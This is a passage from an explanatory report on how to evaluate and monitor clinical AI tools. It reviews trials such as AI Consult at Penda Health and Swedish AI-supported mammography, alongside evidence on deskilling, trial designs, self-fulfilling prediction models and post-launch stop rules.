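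The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the workload. *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* later printed several letters about it. In one of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes one over, and that this is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. This is sensible, though they offer no trial of such practice. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study "hypothesis-generating" and say it needs to be confirmed in proper trials.

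Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
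| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also note that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Mori was an author of both studies, so the disagreement is less likely to come from rivalry between research groups.

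Finding polyps is a visual skill that doctors practise many times a week, so these results may not carry over to risk scores. Few clinicians could ever estimate a 30-day readmission risk precisely, so they have little of that skill to lose. But they could lose the habit of asking patients which tablets they take, and nobody in these studies measured that.

### What checking costs

Thorough review can use up all the time the AI was meant to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts reports for patients with long-term illnesses on how well they are following their treatment. The draft appears on one page, with charts of the patient's readings beside the sentences they support. Physicians usually take at least 15 minutes to write a report by hand.

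Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the text, raised one minor concern and found no serious safety problem. They rated the drafts about as good as their own reports (4.86 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant equally good), but said using them took about as long as writing by hand (4.79, where 5 meant no difference). They checked everything because they remained responsible for it, which Zhang and colleagues call an "accountability paradox".

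This was a small pilot, and the physicians estimated the time instead of recording it. No one planted errors, so it is unclear whether full checking would have caught them. The problem is still plausible. If each check in the invented 200-case table takes three minutes, the clinicians need ten hours to correct 12 errors, or 50 minutes per error. They also add 10 errors, so the net gain is two correct decisions.

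### More review or less

A 2026 scoping review covered 140 studies, published from 2015 to 2025, of clinicians working with AI. Most reported that the AI helped, particularly in reading scans and other diagnostic tests. The benefit depended on whether the tool suited the task and the workflow, on training, and on whether clinicians trusted it to the right degree. Most studies measured short-term performance on a task, so they provide little evidence on whether patients did better.

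The evidence that clinicians improve on AI working alone is weaker than the evidence that AI improves clinicians' work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on written cases with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists. The 46 physicians who answered questions about skin disease improved from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI, but the published figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 87% of the questions that three physicians rated. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

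Some people fairly conclude from these experiments that human review adds little to a good system and can make its results worse. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI. The conclusion is a much weaker guide for a clinic, where the clinician may know something the AI doesn't, as the nurse did about the breathless woman with the 8% score.

Others want to strengthen review, and the warning lights support their case because they raised scores when half the recommendations were wrong. Testing reviewers with planted errors, having them practice without AI, and having them record their own opinion before they see the output might also help, but there is less evidence for these measures. Each also takes more time, and the physicians in Zhang and colleagues' study had already failed to save any.

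The two positions are compatible if clinicians review some outputs closely and others hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar, with checks that depend on the system's confidence. Suppose warning lights mark 50 of the 200 invented cases, including 24 of the 30 errors. If the clinicians check only those 50, in the same way as before, they correct about 10 errors and add one or two. Final decisions are then right in about 89% of cases instead of 86%, and checking takes two and a half hours instead of ten.

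However, about 20 of the AI's errors get through instead of 18, because nobody looks at the six that the lights missed. For booking overdue eye checks, that trade-off is worthwhile. For starting anticoagulants, a clinician should still check every case, and the panel should measure how many errors those checks catch.

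## Finding out whether patients benefit

Patients may be no healthier even if clinicians catch most of an AI system's errors. For a patient to benefit, the output has to be correct, someone has to change the patient's care because of it, the patient has to go along with the change, and the change has to work. Losses at these steps multiply, which is why the invented network's score could flag 60% of future admissions while the nurse visits prevented only 4%.

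An accuracy study covers the first step. To learn about the others, researchers have to compare patients whose care involved the system with similar patients whose care did not.

### Which design answers which question

| Question | Design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff use the system safely in real care? | Small early live study | Whether patients do better |
| Does an offer of help benefit the patients a score flags? | Trial that randomises patients | Whether another way of choosing patients would do as well |
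| Does advice change how clinicians treat everyone they see? | Trial that randomises clinicians | How much colleagues pick up from each other |
| Does a new way of working help a whole practice? | Trial that randomises clinics | Small effects, unless many clinics join |
| Does an offer at the threshold help, if nobody will randomise? | Comparison of patients just above and just below it | Effects on patients far from the threshold |

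In an early live study, which follows silent running, clinicians see the system's output for the first time. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, lists what researchers should report from such a study, including who used the system, how it fitted into their work, how often they departed from its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. Like an early drug trial, an early live study is meant to find problems in a few people before a large trial exposes many.

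*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence for a score that predicts opioid overdoses. The team held four focus groups with clinicians, individually watched six clinicians use the alerts, and ran the system silently for four months. It then switched the alerts on in two practices for four months before starting a trial in 181 practices.

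A live study without a comparison group can't show that patients benefit, however large it is. In the heart-check study by Nadarajah and colleagues, every participant recorded their heart rhythm. The study showed that high scorers had atrial fibrillation more often than low scorers, but it couldn't show what would have happened to either group without the check.

If a clinic has already decided to offer help to everyone whose score is above a threshold and won't randomize the offer, researchers can use a regression discontinuity design. With a threshold of 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly alike, but only the second group gets the offer, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the offer. This works only if the score strictly decides who gets it. A nurse who adds a blood pressure reading to push a worried patient above the threshold spoils the comparison, and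 so does any other service that starts at the same threshold. The result also applies only to patients near 10%, and a patient at 40% may benefit much more or less.

The design gets harder when the clinic updates the model or moves the threshold, because earlier patients' results then influence later patients' scores. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose calculating the score each patient would have had under every earlier version, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores. They tested this on a simulated heart disease programme whose threshold rose from 10% to about 18% to keep referrals at 30% of patients. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. Real records are messier than simulated ones. A clinic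 that wants to use this method needs to keep every version of its model and threshold.

### Why trials often randomise clinicians

Randomising patients suits a score that leads to a separate offer, such as an extra visit, much better than it suits a tool like AI Consult. A clinical officer who learns something from one of the tool's comments will use it with later patients, including those in the comparison group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the 2025 study of the tool at Penda Health, gives some evidence that officers do learn this way. Among officers who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first output was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

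Randomising officers keeps the two groups apart, but it costs precision. Patients of the same officer tend to live in the same area, and the same person chooses their treatment, so their outcomes are more alike than those of strangers. A tenth patient from one officer therefore adds less information than a first patient from another. The usual measure of the loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

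where m is the number of patients per clinician or clinic, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians or clinics. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of unrelated patients who would provide the same information.

The next table applies this to the planning figures of three trials. One is PROSPERA, a Dutch trial of heart disease prevention, which Bongaerts, Vos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving cardiovascular population risk in primary care*.

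| Trial | Who is randomised | Patients in each | ρ | Design effect | What 1,000 patients are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPROVEN | Practices | 8 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 935 |
| AI Consult | Clinical officers | 90 | 0.006 | 1.5 | 667 |
| PROSPERA | Practices | 35 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 370 |

Enrolling more patients at the same practices does little to recover the precision lost because patients within a practice tend to be similar. PROSPERA's plan of 770 patients at 22 practices gives about as much statistical information as 285 independently sampled patients. Enrolling ten times as many patients at those practices would raise that figure only to about 417, whereas doubling the number of practices, with the same number of patients at each, would raise it to about 570.

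Randomising whole clinics would also have stopped officers from passing tips to colleagues in the other trial group at the same clinic. But the trial included only 16 Penda clinics, compared with 103 officers, and two groups of eight clinics can easily differ by chance.

### The AI Consult trial

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an unsuitable prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants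 nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool. Failure was therefore slightly more common with the tool in the raw percentages but less likely with it after adjustment, and neither result shows a clear difference.

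The two can disagree because the groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, the tool group saw 329 patients and the comparison group saw 24. At Pipeline, the tool group saw 90 and the comparison group saw 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can affect the results.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
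|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics' results are combined, because most of its patients came from the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by using a separate underlying failure rate for each clinic and each officer. This also keeps a few very busy officers from dominating the result, as they can in a raw total.

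The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, though a cautious reader shouldn't rely on it heavily. The 103 officers had 196 failures between them, an average of fewer than two each, which gives little information about each officer's underlying rate. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the model pulls every clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence. The tool group also lost more patients to follow-up (61, compared with 29). Randomising officers separately within each clinic would probably have kept the groups more balanced.

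The adjusted result amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital, which is too few to rule out rare harms.

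### Better notes, similar recoveries

Officers with the tool did write better notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. This agrees with the 2025 study, in which Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Physicians who rated a selection of those visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. But in that study too, patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, and the difference could be due to chance.

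The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, although over 95% of those patients did not report feeling unwell afterwards. Most of the errors evidently made little difference to how people felt a few days later. Many patients had illnesses that clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The raters also worked from notes, so they could have mistaken a fuller note for better care. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the 2025 study, which is a reason to give the later trial more weight, although two of the later trial's researchers held stock options in Penda.

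The trial shows that the benefit was lost mainly in how officers responded to the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 284.

AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which Penda chose for the earlier study because it was fast enough to comment before the officer moved on. OpenAI and its competitors have since released far stronger models, which might give more useful advice. But the panel approved of most of the advice that officers ignored, so a stronger model alone may not change much.

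The results for preventive care are discouraging. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes with the tool (50%, compared with 54%). The researchers suggest this may be because the tool identified some people as already having diabetes. In both groups, only about one in 20 of those at risk then had a diabetes test. The trial excluded people who came for planned check-ups, vaccinations or routine antenatal care, so it can't show how the tool would perform in visits meant for prevention. Two weeks is also too short to show whether new blood pressure tablets prevent strokes.

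The one possible saving was on antibiotics. Patients in the tool group spent about 15 US cents less on them, more than the four cents the model cost. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Finding disease and preventing harm

In screening trials too, finding a disease does not necessarily make anyone healthier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the final results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. For half the women, software scored each mammogram, sent most to one radiologist and the most suspicious to two, and marked areas to look at. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram.

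Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next because screening missed them or they grew quickly. These were 12% less common with AI, but that could be due to chance. In interim results, AI reduced the reading work by 44%. The trial is good evidence that AI can take over part of the reading without more cancers being missed. It will take years to learn whether fewer women die.

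A suspicious mammogram leads straight into an established series of tests and treatments, which is an advantage over most risk scores. The path from detection to treatment is less straightforward for atrial fibrillation. *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) describes AMALFI, a trial without AI in which researchers posted heart monitoring patches to older people at raised risk of stroke. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the people offered a patch had a record of atrial fibrillation, compared with 5.4% of the others. But those offered a patch had taken anticoagulants for only half a month longer on average, and about as many had had a stroke (2.7%, compared with 2.5%). A score like FIND-AF could find more cases per patch, but the patients would still have to start treatment and stay on it.

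In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (August 2026), Ong, Johnson and Leeson reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI with about 1.7 million patients. AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 of the trials, but that outcome was mostly an intermediate step in care, such as a test or a diagnosis. About two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year, and only seven had a low risk of bias.

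The pooled results were mixed. Decision support based on medical images cut major events such as heart attacks by 26% (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%). Mobile health programmes with AI lowered systolic blood pressure by about 3 points. AI readings of heart tracings did not clearly help doctors find more cases of heart failure. Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low, so the 26% reduction is better treated as a reason to run larger trials than as an effect clinics should expect.

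### A prediabetes score and its matched controls

The most encouraging result for a risk score in ordinary preventive care comes from a non-randomised study, *Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits* (Olchanski, Skiro and colleagues, 2026). It followed people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but below the level for diabetes. A medical group near Pittsburgh gave its clinicians a model that estimates each patient's three-year risk of diabetes. The model also uses effects from a randomised trial to estimate how far a year-long lifestyle programme or the drug metformin would lower that risk. Nurses calculated the risk the day before each visit.

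Clinicians began to concentrate on the patients who had the most to gain. In the quarter of patients with the highest risk, 74% got a referral to the programme or a prescription for metformin, compared with 8% in the lowest quarter. The researchers then matched 221 patients with 221 similar patients at other practices that had no such model but belonged to the same health system. Within three years, 19.5% of the first group and 27.6% of the second developed diabetes (p = 0.042).

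That would be a large benefit from displaying a risk estimate, and there are reasons to doubt that the estimate caused it. The clinics also trained their staff, changed how they prepared for visits and made prediabetes a priority. All the treated patients came from one enthusiastic medical group, so the comparison is partly between that group and other practices. More of the comparison patients lived in low-income areas (29%, compared with 19% of treated patients), and matching can't correct for unrecorded differences. The model also predicted a 35% risk for the comparison group, well above the 27.6% who developed diabetes. Olchanski and colleagues acknowledge these problems and have since recalibrated the model.

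A rough calculation strengthens the doubt. Of the first 487 people referred to the lifestyle programme, 64 (13%) enrolled. In the original trial, the programme cut the risk of diabetes by 58% and metformin cut it by 31%. Even if all 221 patients had been in the highest-risk quarter, about 7% would have enrolled and 21% would have got metformin. Together these would have lowered diabetes cases by about 11%, but the observed fall was 29%. The rest could have come from conversations that persuaded people to eat differently, as the researchers suggest, or from differences between the practices or chance. A trial that randomised practices could separate the first explanation from the other two.

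### Trials in follow-up care

In 2020, Hong, Eclov and colleagues reported one of the clearest benefits from AI-guided follow-up, in *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy*. A model at Duke University identified 311 courses of radiotherapy in which it put the patient's risk of needing emergency care or a hospital stay above 10%. The team randomly assigned these patients to the usual weekly check-up or to two check-ups a week. During treatment, 22.3% of those checked weekly needed emergency care or a hospital stay, compared with 12.3% of those checked twice a week. Among patients the model had not flagged, 2.7% needed such care.

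The extra check-ups spared about one patient in ten an urgent visit. The low rate among unflagged patients also suggests that the model flagged the right people for check-ups. The check-ups were simple, staff could carry them out within days, and urgent visits happened soon enough to be counted. However, the trial took place at a single hospital, and both groups consisted of flagged patients, so it tested the check-ups rather than the model.

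Choosing the right patients for extra help doesn't benefit them if the help doesn't work. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission* cites a trial of remote support for people with advanced cancer after they left hospital, in which 27.7% of those with the support and 29.2% of those without it returned within 30 days. The support did not depend on AI, but a clinic would have gained little by using AI to choose who got it. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which decision support based on patients' records cut readmissions after discharge by about 17%.

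Nadarajah, Wahab and colleagues reported the results of OPTIMISE-1 in October 2026, in *Specialist-led community-based cardio-kidney-metabolic-pulmonary care in high-risk individuals*. They offered half of 138 people with high FIND-AF scores two appointments with a heart specialist at their local practice. Within six months, 61.8% of that half had started a relevant drug or increased its dose, compared with 22.9% of those under usual care. Most of the difference came from cholesterol-lowering drugs.

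FIND-AF again selected the patients in both groups, so the trial shows that the specialist clinic changes prescribing, but not that the score is a good way to choose patients for it. The score's developers built it to predict atrial fibrillation, and choosing everyone over 75 might have worked just as well. In *Protocol for the OPTIMSE-1 randomised clinical trial*, Nadarajah, Wahab and colleagues (2025) said beforehand that the trial would not determine whether patients' health improved.

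The specialists could recommend drugs but not prescribe them, and family doctors carried out 47 of their 81 recommendations. The family doctors followed nearly all the recommendations for blood pressure drugs but only one of the 12 for obesity drugs, mainly because local prescribing rules were stricter than the national guideline. A panel could have found this obstacle beforehand by asking a local pharmacist.

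### Where the chain held and where it broke

| Study | Furthest step with clear evidence | What failed or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Better written diagnoses and plans | Officers rarely followed red alerts fully, and recovery was similar |
| Swedish mammography trial | More cancers found at screening | Whether fewer women die |
| AMALFI (no AI) | Slightly more treatment | Strokes were no rarer |
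| Prediabetes study | More help offered to people at high risk | Few enrolled, and the cause of the fall in diabetes is unclear |
| Radiotherapy check-ups | Fewer urgent visits | Whether other hospitals would see the same |
| OPTIMISE-1 | More prescriptions | Whether patients took the drugs and had fewer heart attacks |

In these studies, benefits shrank more often because a clinician ignored the AI's output, a local rule blocked it or the patient never enrolled than because the output was wrong. Wrong output was not the main obstacle in any of the studies.

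### How few products have such evidence

Most products have not been tested in trials like these. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and 12 to a published one. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy.

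One reason is that most devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may itself have had no trial. Insurers also often pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves health, so a company has little to gain from a trial that might fail.

The count of three is probably somewhat low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in FDA documents and searched for publications automatically, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance or used another name for the device. A device without a trial may also work well. Because 78% of the devices are for radiology, readers can infer little from the count about readmission scores or note reviewers, many of which never go through clearance. Kenya's regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

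### Trials still to come

Neither mPROVEN nor PROSPERA has reported yet. Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027. In their trial, some practices get no alert about patients at raised risk of an opioid overdose, some get a flag in the record, and some get the flag with prompts to prescribe naloxone, which reverses an overdose, or to justify a risky prescription. Comparing the last two groups will show whether the flag is enough or doctors also need the prompts. Overdoses are too rare to be the main outcome among about 800 patients, so the team scores prescribing from 0 to 3 instead. A good result would therefore not show that the alerts prevent overdoses.

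PROSPERA's results are due in 2028. Its 22 practices either continue as usual or get a list that sorts patients by how much attention they are likely to need, along with training and established risk calculators. The main outcome is the share of patients who, after 18 months, reach all their treatment goals, such as those for blood pressure and cholesterol.

A clinic that doesn't want to wait can build a comparison into its own launch. The invented network whose nurses have time for 800 patients could offer visits to the 400 at highest risk and hold a lottery among the next 800 for the remaining 400 places. A lottery among people with similar scores is fair, and it creates two groups that differ only by chance. One network alone would learn little about admissions. If the average risk of admission in the lottery group is 15%, half of those offered visits accept, and the visits prevent a quarter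 of their admissions, each group needs about 5,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fourteen such networks could get an answer in a year by pooling their results.

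## Monitoring after launch and deciding when to stop

Suppose the invented network hires enough nurses to visit all 2,000 patients its score flags, and every patient accepts. After a year, the statistician repeats the accuracy check that the panel did before launch. Without visits, 300 of the flagged patients would have gone into hospital. The visits prevent a quarter of those admissions, so 225 patients are admitted.

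| | Before launch | After a year of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions among the 2,000 flagged patients | 300 | 225 |
| Admissions among the other 8,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Admission rate in flagged patients (predicted: 15%) | 15% | 11.25% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 53% |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Calibration, sensitivity and net benefit all look worse because the programme prevented 75 admissions. A manager who saw only the right-hand column might cancel the visits, and admissions would go back up by 75.

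Recalibrating the score could also harm patients. Adjusting the predictions to local frequencies made sense before launch, but those frequencies now include the effect of the visits. If the statistician lowers every prediction by a quarter, a man with a 12% risk without visits gets a prediction of 9%. He is then below the 10% threshold and loses the visits that had lowered his risk.

The more admissions the programme prevents, the larger the distortion. If the nurses can see only 800 patients and half accept, the visits prevent 20 admissions. The rate among flagged patients then falls only to 14%, a drop the statistician could easily attribute to chance.

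### Good accuracy alongside harm

Conversely, a model can stay accurate while patients do worse. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed that a model used with a threshold to decide treatment can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. It is harmful for a group of patients if their outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after launch.

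Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it now treats only those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours live for six months, whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 live that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. When the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the model had predicted that these patients would die sooner, and withholding treatment made that prediction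 more accurate.

The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now. The table gives the results van Amsterdam and colleagues derived. The examples are invented, except for radiotherapy.

| Treated before | Treated now | Example | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | A new offer of preventive visits | Harm | Benefit |
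| Everyone | High-risk patients | Phone calls after discharge, cut back to save staff | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Radiotherapy | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | A new rehabilitation course with few places | Benefit | Harm |

Most new preventive programmes fit the first row, so a falling AUC can be a good sign. Rationed follow-up usually fits one of the other three rows. Suppose the network had already been visiting all 10,000 patients, with 500 admissions a year, and used the score to limit visits to the 2,000 flagged patients. Admissions among the other 8,000 would rise from 200 to about 267. Sensitivity would fall from 60% to 53%, as in the first example, but there would be about 67 more admissions.

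Steady calibration doesn't prove success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after launch only if, in every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. For example, if flagged patients have a predicted hospital admission risk of 15%, and 15% are still admitted after the visits begin, the visits have prevented no admissions.

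These results rest on the simplifying assumptions that patients differ in a single yes-or-no characteristic, the old policy treated either everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real scores have many values, and in most clinics some patients were already getting help. Outside events can also hide the effect of treatment. If a bad winter raises the flagged patients' risk from 15% to 20% and the visits prevent a quarter of admissions, the observed rate is still 15%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though the visits work.

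Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomises caregivers the best evidence. They offer the table for reviewing a model that a hospital launched without a proper test, and they don't recommend judging new models by the change in AUC.

### Telling drift from success

Drift is change over time in patients, data or care that alters how a system performs, even if nobody changes the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists among the causes new devices, new coding systems and changes in how common a disease is. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that drift can look just like a successful programme, because preventing bad outcomes in high-risk patients also weakens the link between predictions and outcomes.

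A comparison group can separate the two. If the network offers visits by lottery, the statistician can compare flagged patients who were offered visits with those who were not. In the table, both groups have a predicted risk of 15%, and everyone offered a visit accepts.

| Admissions with an offer | Admissions without an offer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11.25% | 15% | The score is still accurate and the visits work |
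| 11.25% | 11.25% | Risk has drifted down and the visits do nothing |
| 15% | 15% | The score is still accurate and the visits do nothing |
| 15% | 20% | Risk has drifted up and the visits work |

Someone who looked only at the first column could not tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. Each group would need about 1,300 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the first row, and more if some people decline.

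A network that won't assign the AI to clinics at random can introduce it on different dates and compare the clinics that have started using it with those that haven't. Comparing one clinic before and after launch gives weaker evidence, because a flu season or a new heart failure clinic may start at the same time as the AI.

Once the visits clearly work and there are places for everyone, withholding them just to keep a comparison group becomes hard to justify. Without that group, the network can still check that nurses are making the visits and that the score's inputs are sound, but it will know less about whether the score itself has drifted.

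### Whether clinicians stay involved

Much of this work needs clinicians as well as statisticians, but clinicians' involvement may end at launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch.

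The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. The article's title also claims more than the finding supports, because a study that ends at launch may not cover checks that the hospital carried out later. At least one published project does include such checks. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) presents an AI agent whose developers combine continuing clinician feedback with technical monitoring and cost tracking.

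*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* provides evidence that projects can launch without a full monitoring plan. It applied a readiness checklist to two NHS projects after the fact and found that they had completed more of the items on procurement and information governance than of those on monitoring and stop rules. Nobody formally tested whether different assessors would agree on the scores.

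Most US hospitals with predictive AI say they have evaluated or monitored it after launch, but an analyst can do that without any clinician seeing the result.

### A plan with owners and stop rules

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner, a log of versions and changes, and criteria for reassessment that the hospital sets before launch. The next table applies these recommendations to the invented network.

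| What to watch | Owner | How often | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data and number of patients flagged | Engineer | Daily | Number flagged moves more than 20% from its usual level | Pause new offers and use the last reliable list |
| Uptake of visits | Care coordinator | Monthly | Fewer than 40% accept | Ask people why they declined |
| Overrides and their reasons | Clinical owner | Monthly | Five overrides cite the same missing fact | Warn users and ask the developer to add it |
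| Admissions the score missed | Physician and nurse | Quarterly, 20 records | Five have a cause in common | Take the pattern to the panel |
| Accuracy without visits, by clinic and patient group | Statistician | Every six months | Admissions differ from predictions by over 20%, and chance is an unlikely reason | Recalibrate, using only patients without an offer |
| Admissions with and without an offer | Statistician | Yearly | Results rule out a benefit worth the cost | End the visits |
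| Updates to the model or the record software | Engineer | Before each update | Any change to the model or its inputs | Run it silently first and keep the old version ready |
| Serious harm | Clinical owner | Same day | One case that the system may have caused | Suspend that use and investigate |

The numbers are illustrations, and another panel could reasonably choose different ones. Research offers little help in setting them. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found sparse and varied evidence on monitoring methods. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still lists as questions for future studies which measures should trigger action and how to check calibration when outcomes are rare or slow to appear.

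The plan checks each clinic separately because a system can remain accurate overall while it gets worse at one site, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns. If sensitivity halves from 60% to 30% at one of ten equally large clinics, overall sensitivity falls only to 57%.

Stopping for safety requires less evidence than stopping for lack of benefit. One suspicious injury is enough reason to pause, since a few days without the score would do little harm. Ending the visits permanently needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake would take a useful service away from hundreds of people. The plan doesn't use a drop in sensitivity as a reason to stop, because successful visits would cause one.

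A clinic can also stop part of a system. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending particular actions when the conditions that made them safe no longer hold. If software that books eye checks by itself starts choosing the wrong clinic, it can go back to preparing bookings for a nurse to approve. Staff need to know what to do instead when something is stopped. For example, the network could return to phoning its oldest patients if it still has the list.

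### Reporting and tracing incidents

If a software update drops the code for heart failure, and a man misses a visit he should have had and is admitted to hospital, the nurse who notices needs to know whom to tell. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that organisations do not always make clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. It proposes set routes for investigating incidents and informing patients.

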